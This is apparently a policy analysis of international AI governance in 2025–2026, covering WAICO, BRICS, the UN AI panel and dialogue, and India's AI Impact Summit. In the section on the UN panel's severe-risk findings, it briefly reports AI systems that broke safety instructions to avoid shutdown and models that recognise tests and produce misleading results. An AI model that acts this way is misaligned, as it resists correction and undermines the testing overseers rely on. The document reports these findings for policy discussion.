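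WAICO could be a better place than BRICS to create such an evaluator. It is based on a treaty and will have a permanent secretariat, and no member has a veto. The Council, on which every member sits, must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. The Council may also create subsidiary bodies, so South Africa, as a founding member, could propose independent evaluation there and succeed without every member's support. But an evaluator in Shanghai would have the same trouble as a BRICS one in getting access to American models and proving its independence.

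Members will fund WAICO partly through annual contributions. Their payments will follow classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for mail, and the Council may take their level of development into account. WAICO may also earn income from projects and accept funds from outside governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. That last condition would be important if WAICO tested its donors' products.

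WAICO is not yet running. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify. Magliveras worries that WAICO might start work with only three members, two of which would make a quorum. That would be legal, but WAICO would hardly be an international organisation in any useful sense.

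WAICO's plans have also moved away from rule-making. In July Xinhua listed three priorities: building capacity, matching supply and demand through practical projects, and supporting the United Nations. The list doesn't include the guidelines Ma promised a year earlier, although members are to exchange good practice and seek consensus on policy. Xinhua added that membership would not interfere with cooperation with other countries or place "unnecessary constraints" on anyone's AI development. This makes it easier for governments to join, but it also suggests that China doesn't plan to use WAICO to restrain developers, at least for now.

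### If Beijing limits its own models

Stan contrasted Xi's offer with reports that Beijing was weighing curbs on Chinese models. The two policies may be consistent, since a government can encourage the release of most models and restrict a few. The European Union's AI Act does something similar. Stan explains that it exempts providers of free and open models from some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", and that regulators have been able to fine providers since August 2026. China already has domestic AI safety rules, so a rule restricting releases would not be surprising.

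The effect on other countries would depend on the kind of limit. If China required a safety test before a company could publish a model's weights, partner countries would wait longer for new models but gain a check that few of them could perform themselves. The test would be the first real safety condition on the offer, even if China introduced it for its own reasons. Partners would benefit most if the testers published their results, because a buyer in Nairobi may worry about different failures than a regulator in Beijing does.

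If Beijing instead kept the weights of its strongest models in China, foreign users could download only older or smaller ones. Those would work almost as well for spotting crop disease, but not for defending a bank against an attacker who uses the latest system. Chinese companies might still sell access to the strongest models through their own services, but governments would then depend on a supplier again, which open weights help them avoid.

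A country that had already built public services on a Chinese open model could keep running its copy for years, but without new versions, that copy would soon fall behind newer models. Switching to another supplier would mean testing the new model, adapting it to local languages and retraining staff.

China's motive for limiting access to a model would also matter. A limit meant to stop someone from making a pathogen would protect everyone, including people in countries denied the model, while one meant to keep a commercial or military lead would protect only China. Other countries might not be able to tell which motive applied, because either limit would keep the best models in China and officials could call it a security measure. Partners could reduce this uncertainty by asking China to publish its criteria, give notice of any change and keep fixing models already in use. Xi offered none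 of these in New Delhi, and China's year as BRICS chair would be a good time to ask.

### Wider access or a new dependence

Supporters of the programme see it as a way for poorer countries to get technology that the market would otherwise deny them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports a similar view from António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, who said at the WAICO launch that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His remark was more about who makes the rules than who gets the models. WAICO has a good claim to offering countries a say in the rules, because any state may apply to join and the agreement contains no political or technical criteria.

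China has some record of delivering help on this scale. Xi told the BRICS leaders that China had carried out more than 2,000 projects with partners in five years and trained more than 200,000 people under its Global Development Initiative, a broad aid and cooperation programme. These are the Chinese government's own figures, but they suggest that it could easily provide 5,000 places on AI courses. Commercial companies have little reason to train officials in countries that cannot afford their products, and even less reason to build weather warning systems for them.

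Critics expect these countries to replace one foreign supplier with another. Kapoor and Saad think many countries with little AI capacity may soon "flock to China". They see a difficult choice for countries that, like India, fear dependence but have yet to develop sovereign AI. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in India's World, writes that China wants to show leadership while the United States withdraws, and hopes to win support in the Global South for a "state-centric" view of how to govern technology.

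Xi's other four initiatives in New Delhi give the critics some of their best evidence. He proposed a BRICS cloud platform for digital industry, Chinese help with smart factories and their "standards and norms", an alliance to train engineers and recognise each other's qualifications, and a trade initiative that included an "intelligent portal". If a factory uses Chinese machines, Chinese standards and engineers trained on both, its managers will find it natural to buy Chinese AI as well, even if nobody requires them to. The BRICS centre's 55 matching events also have an obvious commercial use for Chinese suppliers.

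Some evidence counts against this reading. BRICS members signed an agreement on standards in Bengaluru in July 2026, which China Daily calls the group's first joint move into international AI standards. They signed it in India, under an Indian chair, so China may not get to write the standards alone. WAICO's voting rules could also let smaller members outvote China, and releasing open weights would be an unusual way to make customers dependent on a supplier.

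The two readings fit different parts of the offer. A downloaded model creates fairly little dependence, provided the country has its own computers and people who can maintain it. A cloud service creates much more, because the supplier can switch it off. Standards and training fall somewhere between, because their effects are slow and hard to reverse. Poor countries are likely to need the cloud most, so they would also be most at risk of dependence.

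China counts events, projects and trainees, but these figures don't show which effect is larger. A finance minister deciding whether to accept the offer would want to know how many public bodies use Chinese models, how many could run them on equipment they control, and how much it would cost to stop using them. An American supplier should have to answer the same questions.

### Results on the five questions

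| Question | BRICS open-source zone | WAICO agreement | Xi's Shanghai speech and the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | No | No: only AI risks in general | Yes: loss of human control |
| Testing of models required? | No | No | Partly: a call for a testing system |
| Incidents reported? | No | No | Partly: a call to share information on threats |
| Evaluating body created? | No | No, though the Council may create bodies | No |
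| Anything binding or verified? | No | A binding treaty, with no known duty on safety | No |

China does best on safety where it only makes recommendations. The projects it will pay for or host, the zone and WAICO, have almost no safety content yet.

Unlike BRICS, WAICO places legal obligations on members that ratify its agreement. They must pay their share of the budget and give at least a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras thinks the organisation could also produce binding principles on AI without a further treaty. These would improve safety only if a two-thirds majority wanted rules that slow some developers down, and China has been recruiting members by assuring them that they won't face unnecessary rules.

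## The Group of 77 and the UN's AI panel and dialogue

Most developing countries would rather settle the rules for AI at the United Nations than at a summit hosted by a rich country. They negotiate there as the Group of 77, a bloc founded by 77 governments in 1964 that now has more than 130 members. Eight of the ten BRICS members belong to it, and Russia does not. China doesn't count itself as a member but lets the bloc speak for it, so the official name is "the Group of 77 and China".

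The UN now has two bodies for civilian AI, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. In July 2026 the panel warned that nobody has reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. Days later the Group of 77 welcomed the panel's report but cited only its findings on inequality.

### Why the United Nations

The Group's main argument is that rules for AI will fail if the countries with "the greatest technological capabilities" write them alone. In a statement that Uruguay delivered at the first dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) made this argument and called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The South Centre, a Geneva research organisation run by developing countries, also rejected decisions by "a handful of large economies alone" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

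The complaint has some basis. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Voting strength probably matters too. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and the Group's members hold about two-thirds of those votes. In a smaller forum, the host chooses which countries to invite, as Britain did for the Bletchley summit.

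BRICS foreign ministers took the same side when they met in New York on 26 September 2025. In their joint statement, they called for "collective efforts at the United Nations on AI governance" that would ensure the sovereignty of states, trustworthy systems and fair access to the resources needed to develop AI. They named no danger from AI in that paragraph, but two paragraphs later they mentioned deepfakes alongside malicious software and cybercrime.

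The drawback of the UN is that General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments or companies. Wording that 193 governments accept is also likely to be at least as diluted as a BRICS text. A few countries that host frontier developers could reach an agreement faster and order those developers to follow it, but a country like Malawi would have no part in writing it.

### Two resolutions in 2024

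In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI on 21 March and a Chinese-led one on 1 July, both without a vote. The US draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), first circulated with 55 sponsors, including Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By adoption it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's text had more than 140 sponsors, and the United States supported it.

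The American and Chinese resolutions overlap a great deal, although their titles suggest that one is about safety and the other about development. Both open their list of decisions with the same promise to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The Americans presented safe AI as a way to reach the UN's development goals sooner. In the Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), governments encourage training, technology transfer on agreed terms, joint laboratories and more financing for developing countries.

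The two resolutions differ most on risk. Both contain nearly the same warning about the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI without adequate safeguards. The US-led resolution then lists possible consequences, including deeper inequality, discrimination, unreliable information, invasions of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The corresponding sentence in the China-led resolution ends with "potential risks and challenges". BRICS leaders were as vague as the China-led resolution when they met in New Delhi two years later.

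The US-led resolution also encourages countries to evaluate and test AI systems for risks before deployment, and to set up ways for users and outsiders to report technical weaknesses, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents". Each country may apply these measures in line with its own priorities. The Bletchley governments had agreed to nothing on incidents four months earlier. No BRICS member called for a vote, so the group's governments have allowed the UN to adopt more on incident reporting than they have ever written into a BRICS declaration.

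Neither resolution mentions loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. When the American representative introduced the first one, she spoke of the many existential challenges AI poses, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But her main example of harm was fake content in an election year.

China's resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. ABC News reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to attack a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. In the debate, access to AI therefore meant both help for poor countries and an end to American restrictions on China.

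In September 2025 the BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed the China-led resolution, citing it by number. Their paragraph on AI does not mention the US-led resolution, although several of their governments had sponsored it.

### The terms of the panel and the dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, and with it decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Governments took another eleven months to agree on how the two would work. The Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

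The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their task is to review "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and write an annual summary report, with shorter briefs when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments that a risk exists but not which law to pass. The Assembly gave them no right to inspect a model or demand data from a company.

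The dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Safe AI is the first of its seven listed topics, followed by gaps in capacity. Later ones include human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a negotiated text. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

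Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts of the resolution. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), they mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the earlier Compact. In the third, they wrote that the resolution "focuses on" civilian AI. By the fourth, in July 2025, they had limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to it. It is unclear who asked for the change. Because of the limit, the panel considers the malicious use of chemical and biological technology outside its mandate wherever it touches on military matters. This line is awkward to draw because terrorists and armies can use the same knowledge of pathogens.

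Developing countries got most of what they wanted on representation. The Assembly required geographical balance and attention to countries at different levels of technological development. It also reserved one of the two co-chair positions in each body for a developing country and allowed no more than two panel members of any one nationality.

The Group of 77 did less well on funding. The UN secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly only encouraged governments, companies and foundations to help, for example by paying for delegates from poor countries to travel. In April 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) was still stressing the need for travel support. At the adoption, Iraq's delegate said on the Group's behalf that its "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for a compromise on core priorities such as capacity-building, according to the United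 Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The statement suggests that the Group had made concessions, most likely on funding.

The UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

### Forty seats and one contested vote

UN members divide themselves into five regional groups, mainly for elections. Sorting the panel by nationality gives this result:

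| UN regional group | Seats | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
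| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

Nineteen of the panel's 40 members come from the Group of 77 and China. Ten come from BRICS countries, and Indonesia is the only BRICS country without a seat. African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's membership but hold a fifth of the seats, while the Western group makes up about 15% of the UN's membership and holds well over a third of the seats. Africa's share of the seats is still larger than its share of AI research. The list shows where the experts are from, not where they work, so it may overstate how much of their expertise is available to their home governments.

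The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026. This time the United States demanded a vote, and the appointments passed by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies voted in favour along with Russia, China and many developing countries, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

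The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so she was presumably objecting to what it might lead to. Less than two years earlier, the United States had led the UN's first resolution on AI.

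Ukraine, whose objection was narrower, supported the panel but said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and that these links raised concerns about a conflict of interest. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The UN's account of the meeting does not record China, Iran or Uruguay asking the panel to study severe risks.

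### What the panel found on severe risks

The panel studied them anyway. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 was far more direct than any joint text from BRICS leaders. The members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

*Loss of control.* The members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. This weakens testing, the usual safeguard, because a model that behaves well only during a test will still pass it.

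The panel described how advanced models had found flaws in widely used software within weeks, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders found these flaws first, but an attacker could use the same ability. The panel took much of this account from Anthropic, which built the model, and from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

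The members were more cautious about biological weapons. They said studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop a dangerous biological agent, but they listed the size of the risk among the things scientists don't yet know.

The report represents "broad consensus" among the experts, none of whom had to endorse every point. It binds no government, so it does not mean that India or Brazil now accepts the danger of losing control of AI. But the warning does not come only from rich countries. The co-chair from a developing country, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Her co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

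### How the Group of 77 used the report

Governments discussed the findings at the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is more than five times as many countries as signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay said the report "confirms, through scientific evidence, many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". Uruguay highlighted three, all of which appear in the report: a few actors hold most of the models, data, computing power and expertise; countries differ widely in their access to AI and their capacity to govern it; and without investment, AI may deepen inequality. The panel estimated that 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers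 is in the United States and 15% is in China. Uruguay did not mention deception, loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", a phrase the South Centre also used in Geneva. It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing for it, a dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. The Group addressed safety in one paragraph near the end of the speech. It recognised the importance of safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can apply them.

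China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, took the same position in a speech on the theme of "Bridging AI Divides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). CADE lists these divides among the meeting's recurring themes, along with infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation.

A statement for more than 130 governments has to keep to what they all want, and they had only five days to read the report. The point about support is sound, since telling a ministry with no AI specialists to oversee frontier models achieves nothing. The Group asked for stronger "regulatory authorities", and the panel names national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build capacity. The Group could have asked for money to set up such institutes. That request would have covered both development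 aid and AI safety, and the Group's members probably would not have objected.

### Knowledge these countries lack at home

The panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable AI models. Whether the panel's work fills this gap depends on what a government needs to know.

The UN panel's report is a good, free and readable account of the evidence from people whom no single government chose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) had already reviewed the same field for a series that the Bletchley governments requested, and the UN panel relies on it for several of its points about risk. Bengio leads that series too, and the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran has contributed to both. The UN report mostly adds standing, because an Ethiopian or Egyptian official can cite it at a BRICS meeting as the work of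 a body that their own government helped to create.

It also adds evidence on harms that a report written for rich countries might miss. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language.

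The panel is much less useful for checking a particular system, because its experts review research and do not test models. A health ministry checking whether a model is safe before buying it will find good background in the report but no assessment of that model. Much of the research is also not independent of the companies. The panel observes that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel is independent of governments and companies, but it still depends on company data.

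The pace of AI progress is another difficulty for a panel that reports annually. The panel cites a finding that the length of some software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, models will handle tasks three to eight times as long from one report to the next. Thematic briefs could help, but loss of control is not among the subjects planned so far, which include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

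Some of the evidence also conflicts with what BRICS governments want. The panel agrees with them that open-weight models make countries less dependent on suppliers, but it rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none" and notes that researchers consistently call for safety evaluations before release. A government that relied on the panel to understand the risks would have to ask for such evaluations of the Chinese models it hopes to receive.

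The panel gives these countries a reliable warning, but not the means to verify what a company tells them. For that they would need their own laboratories and staff, or a shared body like the evaluation mechanism Ramaphosa proposed to BRICS in September. The warning seems to have had little effect on BRICS so far. Ten weeks after the report appeared, the leaders of nine countries with experts on the panel were still writing about unspecified "potential risks".

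### The five questions

| Question | US-led resolution, 2024 | China-led resolution, 2024 | Panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named? | No: accidents and malicious actors in general terms | No: "potential risks and challenges" | Yes, by the panel's experts; not in the Group of 77's statement |
| Testing of models required? | No, but the Assembly encouraged it before deployment | No | No |
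| Incidents reported? | Encouraged, through reports by users and outsiders | No | No: the panel only describes schemes that others run |
| Evaluating body created? | No | No | No: the panel reviews research but tests nothing |
| Anything binding or verified? | No | No | No |

Only scientists speaking in a personal capacity have given a clear "yes." Governments will have their best chance to adopt that position in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second dialogue look for common understandings in New York. The Group of 77 has enough members to make severe risks one of the priorities there, if they want to.

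## India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, less than two months after taking the BRICS chair. It was the first summit held in a developing country in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Ninety countries have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

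The summit was a global meeting rather than a BRICS one. The United States, the United Kingdom and nearly every BRICS member endorsed the same text, which did not address frontier risk, so this omission is not unique to BRICS.

### How "safety" became "impact"

Governments still concentrated on frontier AI at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They called for more national safety institutes and a network to link them, and sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments. No BRICS member endorsed the leaders' declaration. The emphasis moved towards sustainability and inclusion at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration,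 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

India deliberately changed the focus of the summit series. According to Carnegie, earlier hosts asked how to develop and govern the most capable models safely, while India asked how countries could use AI to help people whom technology has so far served badly. The organisers arranged the programme around one "mantra" (impact), three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars.

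The summit was also open to the public, unlike the closed meeting at Bletchley. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000, in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), to 600,000, from Singh and colleagues. The Brookings researchers, who were there, thought the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

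During the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that Nolan describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI. India did this while chairing BRICS, which makes it unlikely that it was using the summit to promote a common BRICS position. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, places India between the European Union's binding rules and Washington's opposition to global governance, but nearer to Washington because India talked far more about opportunity than risk and did not promote binding regulation.

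### Seven pillars, one of them on trust

The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with its list of endorsers, is fewer than a thousand words long. Under each pillar, the governments state an aim and acknowledge one or two separate initiatives.

| Pillar | Main aim | Initiative acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access for all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
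| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trust, as a condition of AI's benefits | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, with a guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure and collaboration | Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | Platform for exchanging experience |
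| Human capital | Skills, training and AI literacy | Principles for reskilling; workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Affordable systems that use less energy | Guiding principles; infrastructure playbook |

Only the third pillar deals with safety or trust. It is three sentences long and doesn't oblige any government or company to act. In the first sentence, the governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to AI's benefits. In the second, they say it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects", and they recognise the value of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In the third, they recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons.

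"Secure" means something slightly different from "safe". In computing, security usually means protecting a system from attackers, such as a thief who copies a model's weights. Safety also means protecting people from the system, since even a perfectly secure model could teach a novice to make a pathogen.

The organisers had used the word "safe" or "safety" until late in the preparations. Their working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and in December 2025 the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025) described plans for an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, already used "Secure and Trusted AI" for the pillar and "Trusted AI Commons" for the commons. The pillar's wording did not change afterwards.

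It is unclear who asked for the new vocabulary. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a year earlier, and the United States had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, so both would probably have found it easier to sign a text that said "secure". The choice would have mattered less to China, because one Chinese word means both "safe" and "secure".

The declaration is clearly not legally binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the governments mostly "take note" of the initiatives rather than endorse them. They end by looking forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but set no date, budget or task.

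Many of these themes reappeared in September, when India chaired the BRICS summit. The AI passage in the BRICS New Delhi Declaration covers every pillar except social empowerment and human capital. Indian officials probably carried the themes from one text to the other. The BRICS leaders mentioned risks without specifying them, which was still more than the governments at the AI Impact Summit had said.

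### Who endorsed it

India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," Vaishnaw told reporters on Friday 20 February, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). India had more than 70 by then, and he hoped to pass 80. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text when India released it on Saturday.

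Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised the total from 88 to 91 within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Some accounts give 92 countries, apparently by counting every entry as a country.

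Every BRICS member except South Africa is on the list, nine of the ten, compared with five for Bletchley. Saudi Arabia also endorsed the text, as did four of the ten partner countries (Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan). No public explanation links South Africa's absence to Ramaphosa's call for mandatory safety measures seven months later, and South Africa had not signed the Bletchley Declaration either.

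The American endorsement was the bigger surprise. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington can still accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its past position. It had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text did not go far enough on national security, yet the governments that signed in New Delhi named no threat to national security.

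Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and India deserves credit for getting all four to sign. But the declaration is unlikely to constrain them much, because governments at war with each other could sign it within days without changing their policies.

### Safety work beside the declaration

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among them, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The companies made two promises:

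- They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- They will strengthen the evaluation of AI across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the aim of building "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with flexibility in the choice of methods.

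The promise on languages could help close the gap in safeguards that the UN panel later described, depending on what the companies test. An evaluator might check whether a model answers a farmer's question correctly in Tamil, or whether it refuses the same dangerous requests in Tamil that it refuses in English. The stated purpose, better performance for diverse populations, suggests the first kind of test. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had made commitments specifically about the safety of frontier models.

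The usage data would be valuable to a labour ministry but of little use for finding accidents, because a single case in which a model helped an attacker would not show up in data aggregated from millions of conversations.

The Trusted AI Commons is the most substantial safety work from the summit. As CPPR describes the plan, it would be an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing methods, ways to reduce bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. Twenty-two countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, had endorsed it by the end of February, as had the children's agency UNICEF, but the United States had not.

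Free tools and a tested benchmark would help governments check whether software for allocating benefits is fair. They would help less with frontier models, which are much harder to test. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* makes the related objection that safety "requires more than narrow technical tools" and also depends on legal and institutional reform.

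Frontier risk did come up during the week, when Yoshua Bengio presented the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the summit. According to Brookings, the report covers model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that passes a set threshold, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Ministers in New Delhi therefore had a current account of the dangers and of some possible responses, but they did not mention the report in their declaration.

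Other discussions took place at side events, including three that the group AI Safety Connect held that week. The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* describes the second, at a New Delhi hotel. Brookings reports that participants in such sessions discussed how models outgrow the tests meant to measure them.

### What India and its partners have delivered since

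The Global AI Impact Commons is online, and its entries follow a standard format that covers each project's results, partners, and funding and staffing needs. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. African partners are now piloting it, helped by a shared common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will become an unreliable archive without permanent funding and staff. They also want it to include "failure stories", including accounts of projects that harmed users. This would be a modest form of incident reporting, covering public projects more than frontier laboratories.

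Progress on safety is harder to see. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, includes the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a guidance note on AI governance and a paper on child safety. Organisers invited developers to submit open-source tools for the commons by 31 March, but it is unclear whether a working repository now exists.

There is also no public evidence that the thirteen companies have reported on their promises. In mid-May, South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) described such reporting as an intention, to be carried out through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a disclosure scheme that the G7 countries developed and the OECD runs. That scheme is also voluntary, so a company that misses its promise on languages does not have to disclose it.

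### India's case

India's argument starts from the declaration's first line, that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares its benefits. Most people live in countries that build no frontier models. They are likely to meet more ordinary failures first, such as a clinic that cannot afford an AI system or a chatbot that doesn't understand a patient's language. A summit concerned only with the most capable models offers these people little and lets the countries that own the models decide what counts as a problem. Singh and colleagues therefore defend development as a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI, rather than something to take up after safety.

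Like many developing countries, India is concerned that rules for AI may protect those already ahead and that poorer governments lack the means to supervise it. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state in India's foreign ministry, said at the UN dialogue in July that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

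The capacity argument is convincing, and the Trusted AI Commons is a sensible response to it. But the minister also said the summit reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, none of which appear in the declaration.

The summit declaration is weak even on access. The governments promised no money or computing power, and Nolan observes that they avoided addressing the concentration of frontier AI in a few countries and companies. Guterres called at the summit for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, but the declaration does not mention it. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) welcomes the wider agenda but also reports experts' doubts that the summit could change the course of international governance.

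### The critics' case

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" with more urgency than ever. He said none of this reached the official outcome. That is accurate for the declaration but a little harsh on the wider output, which included a paper on child safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would lead to binding international agreements.

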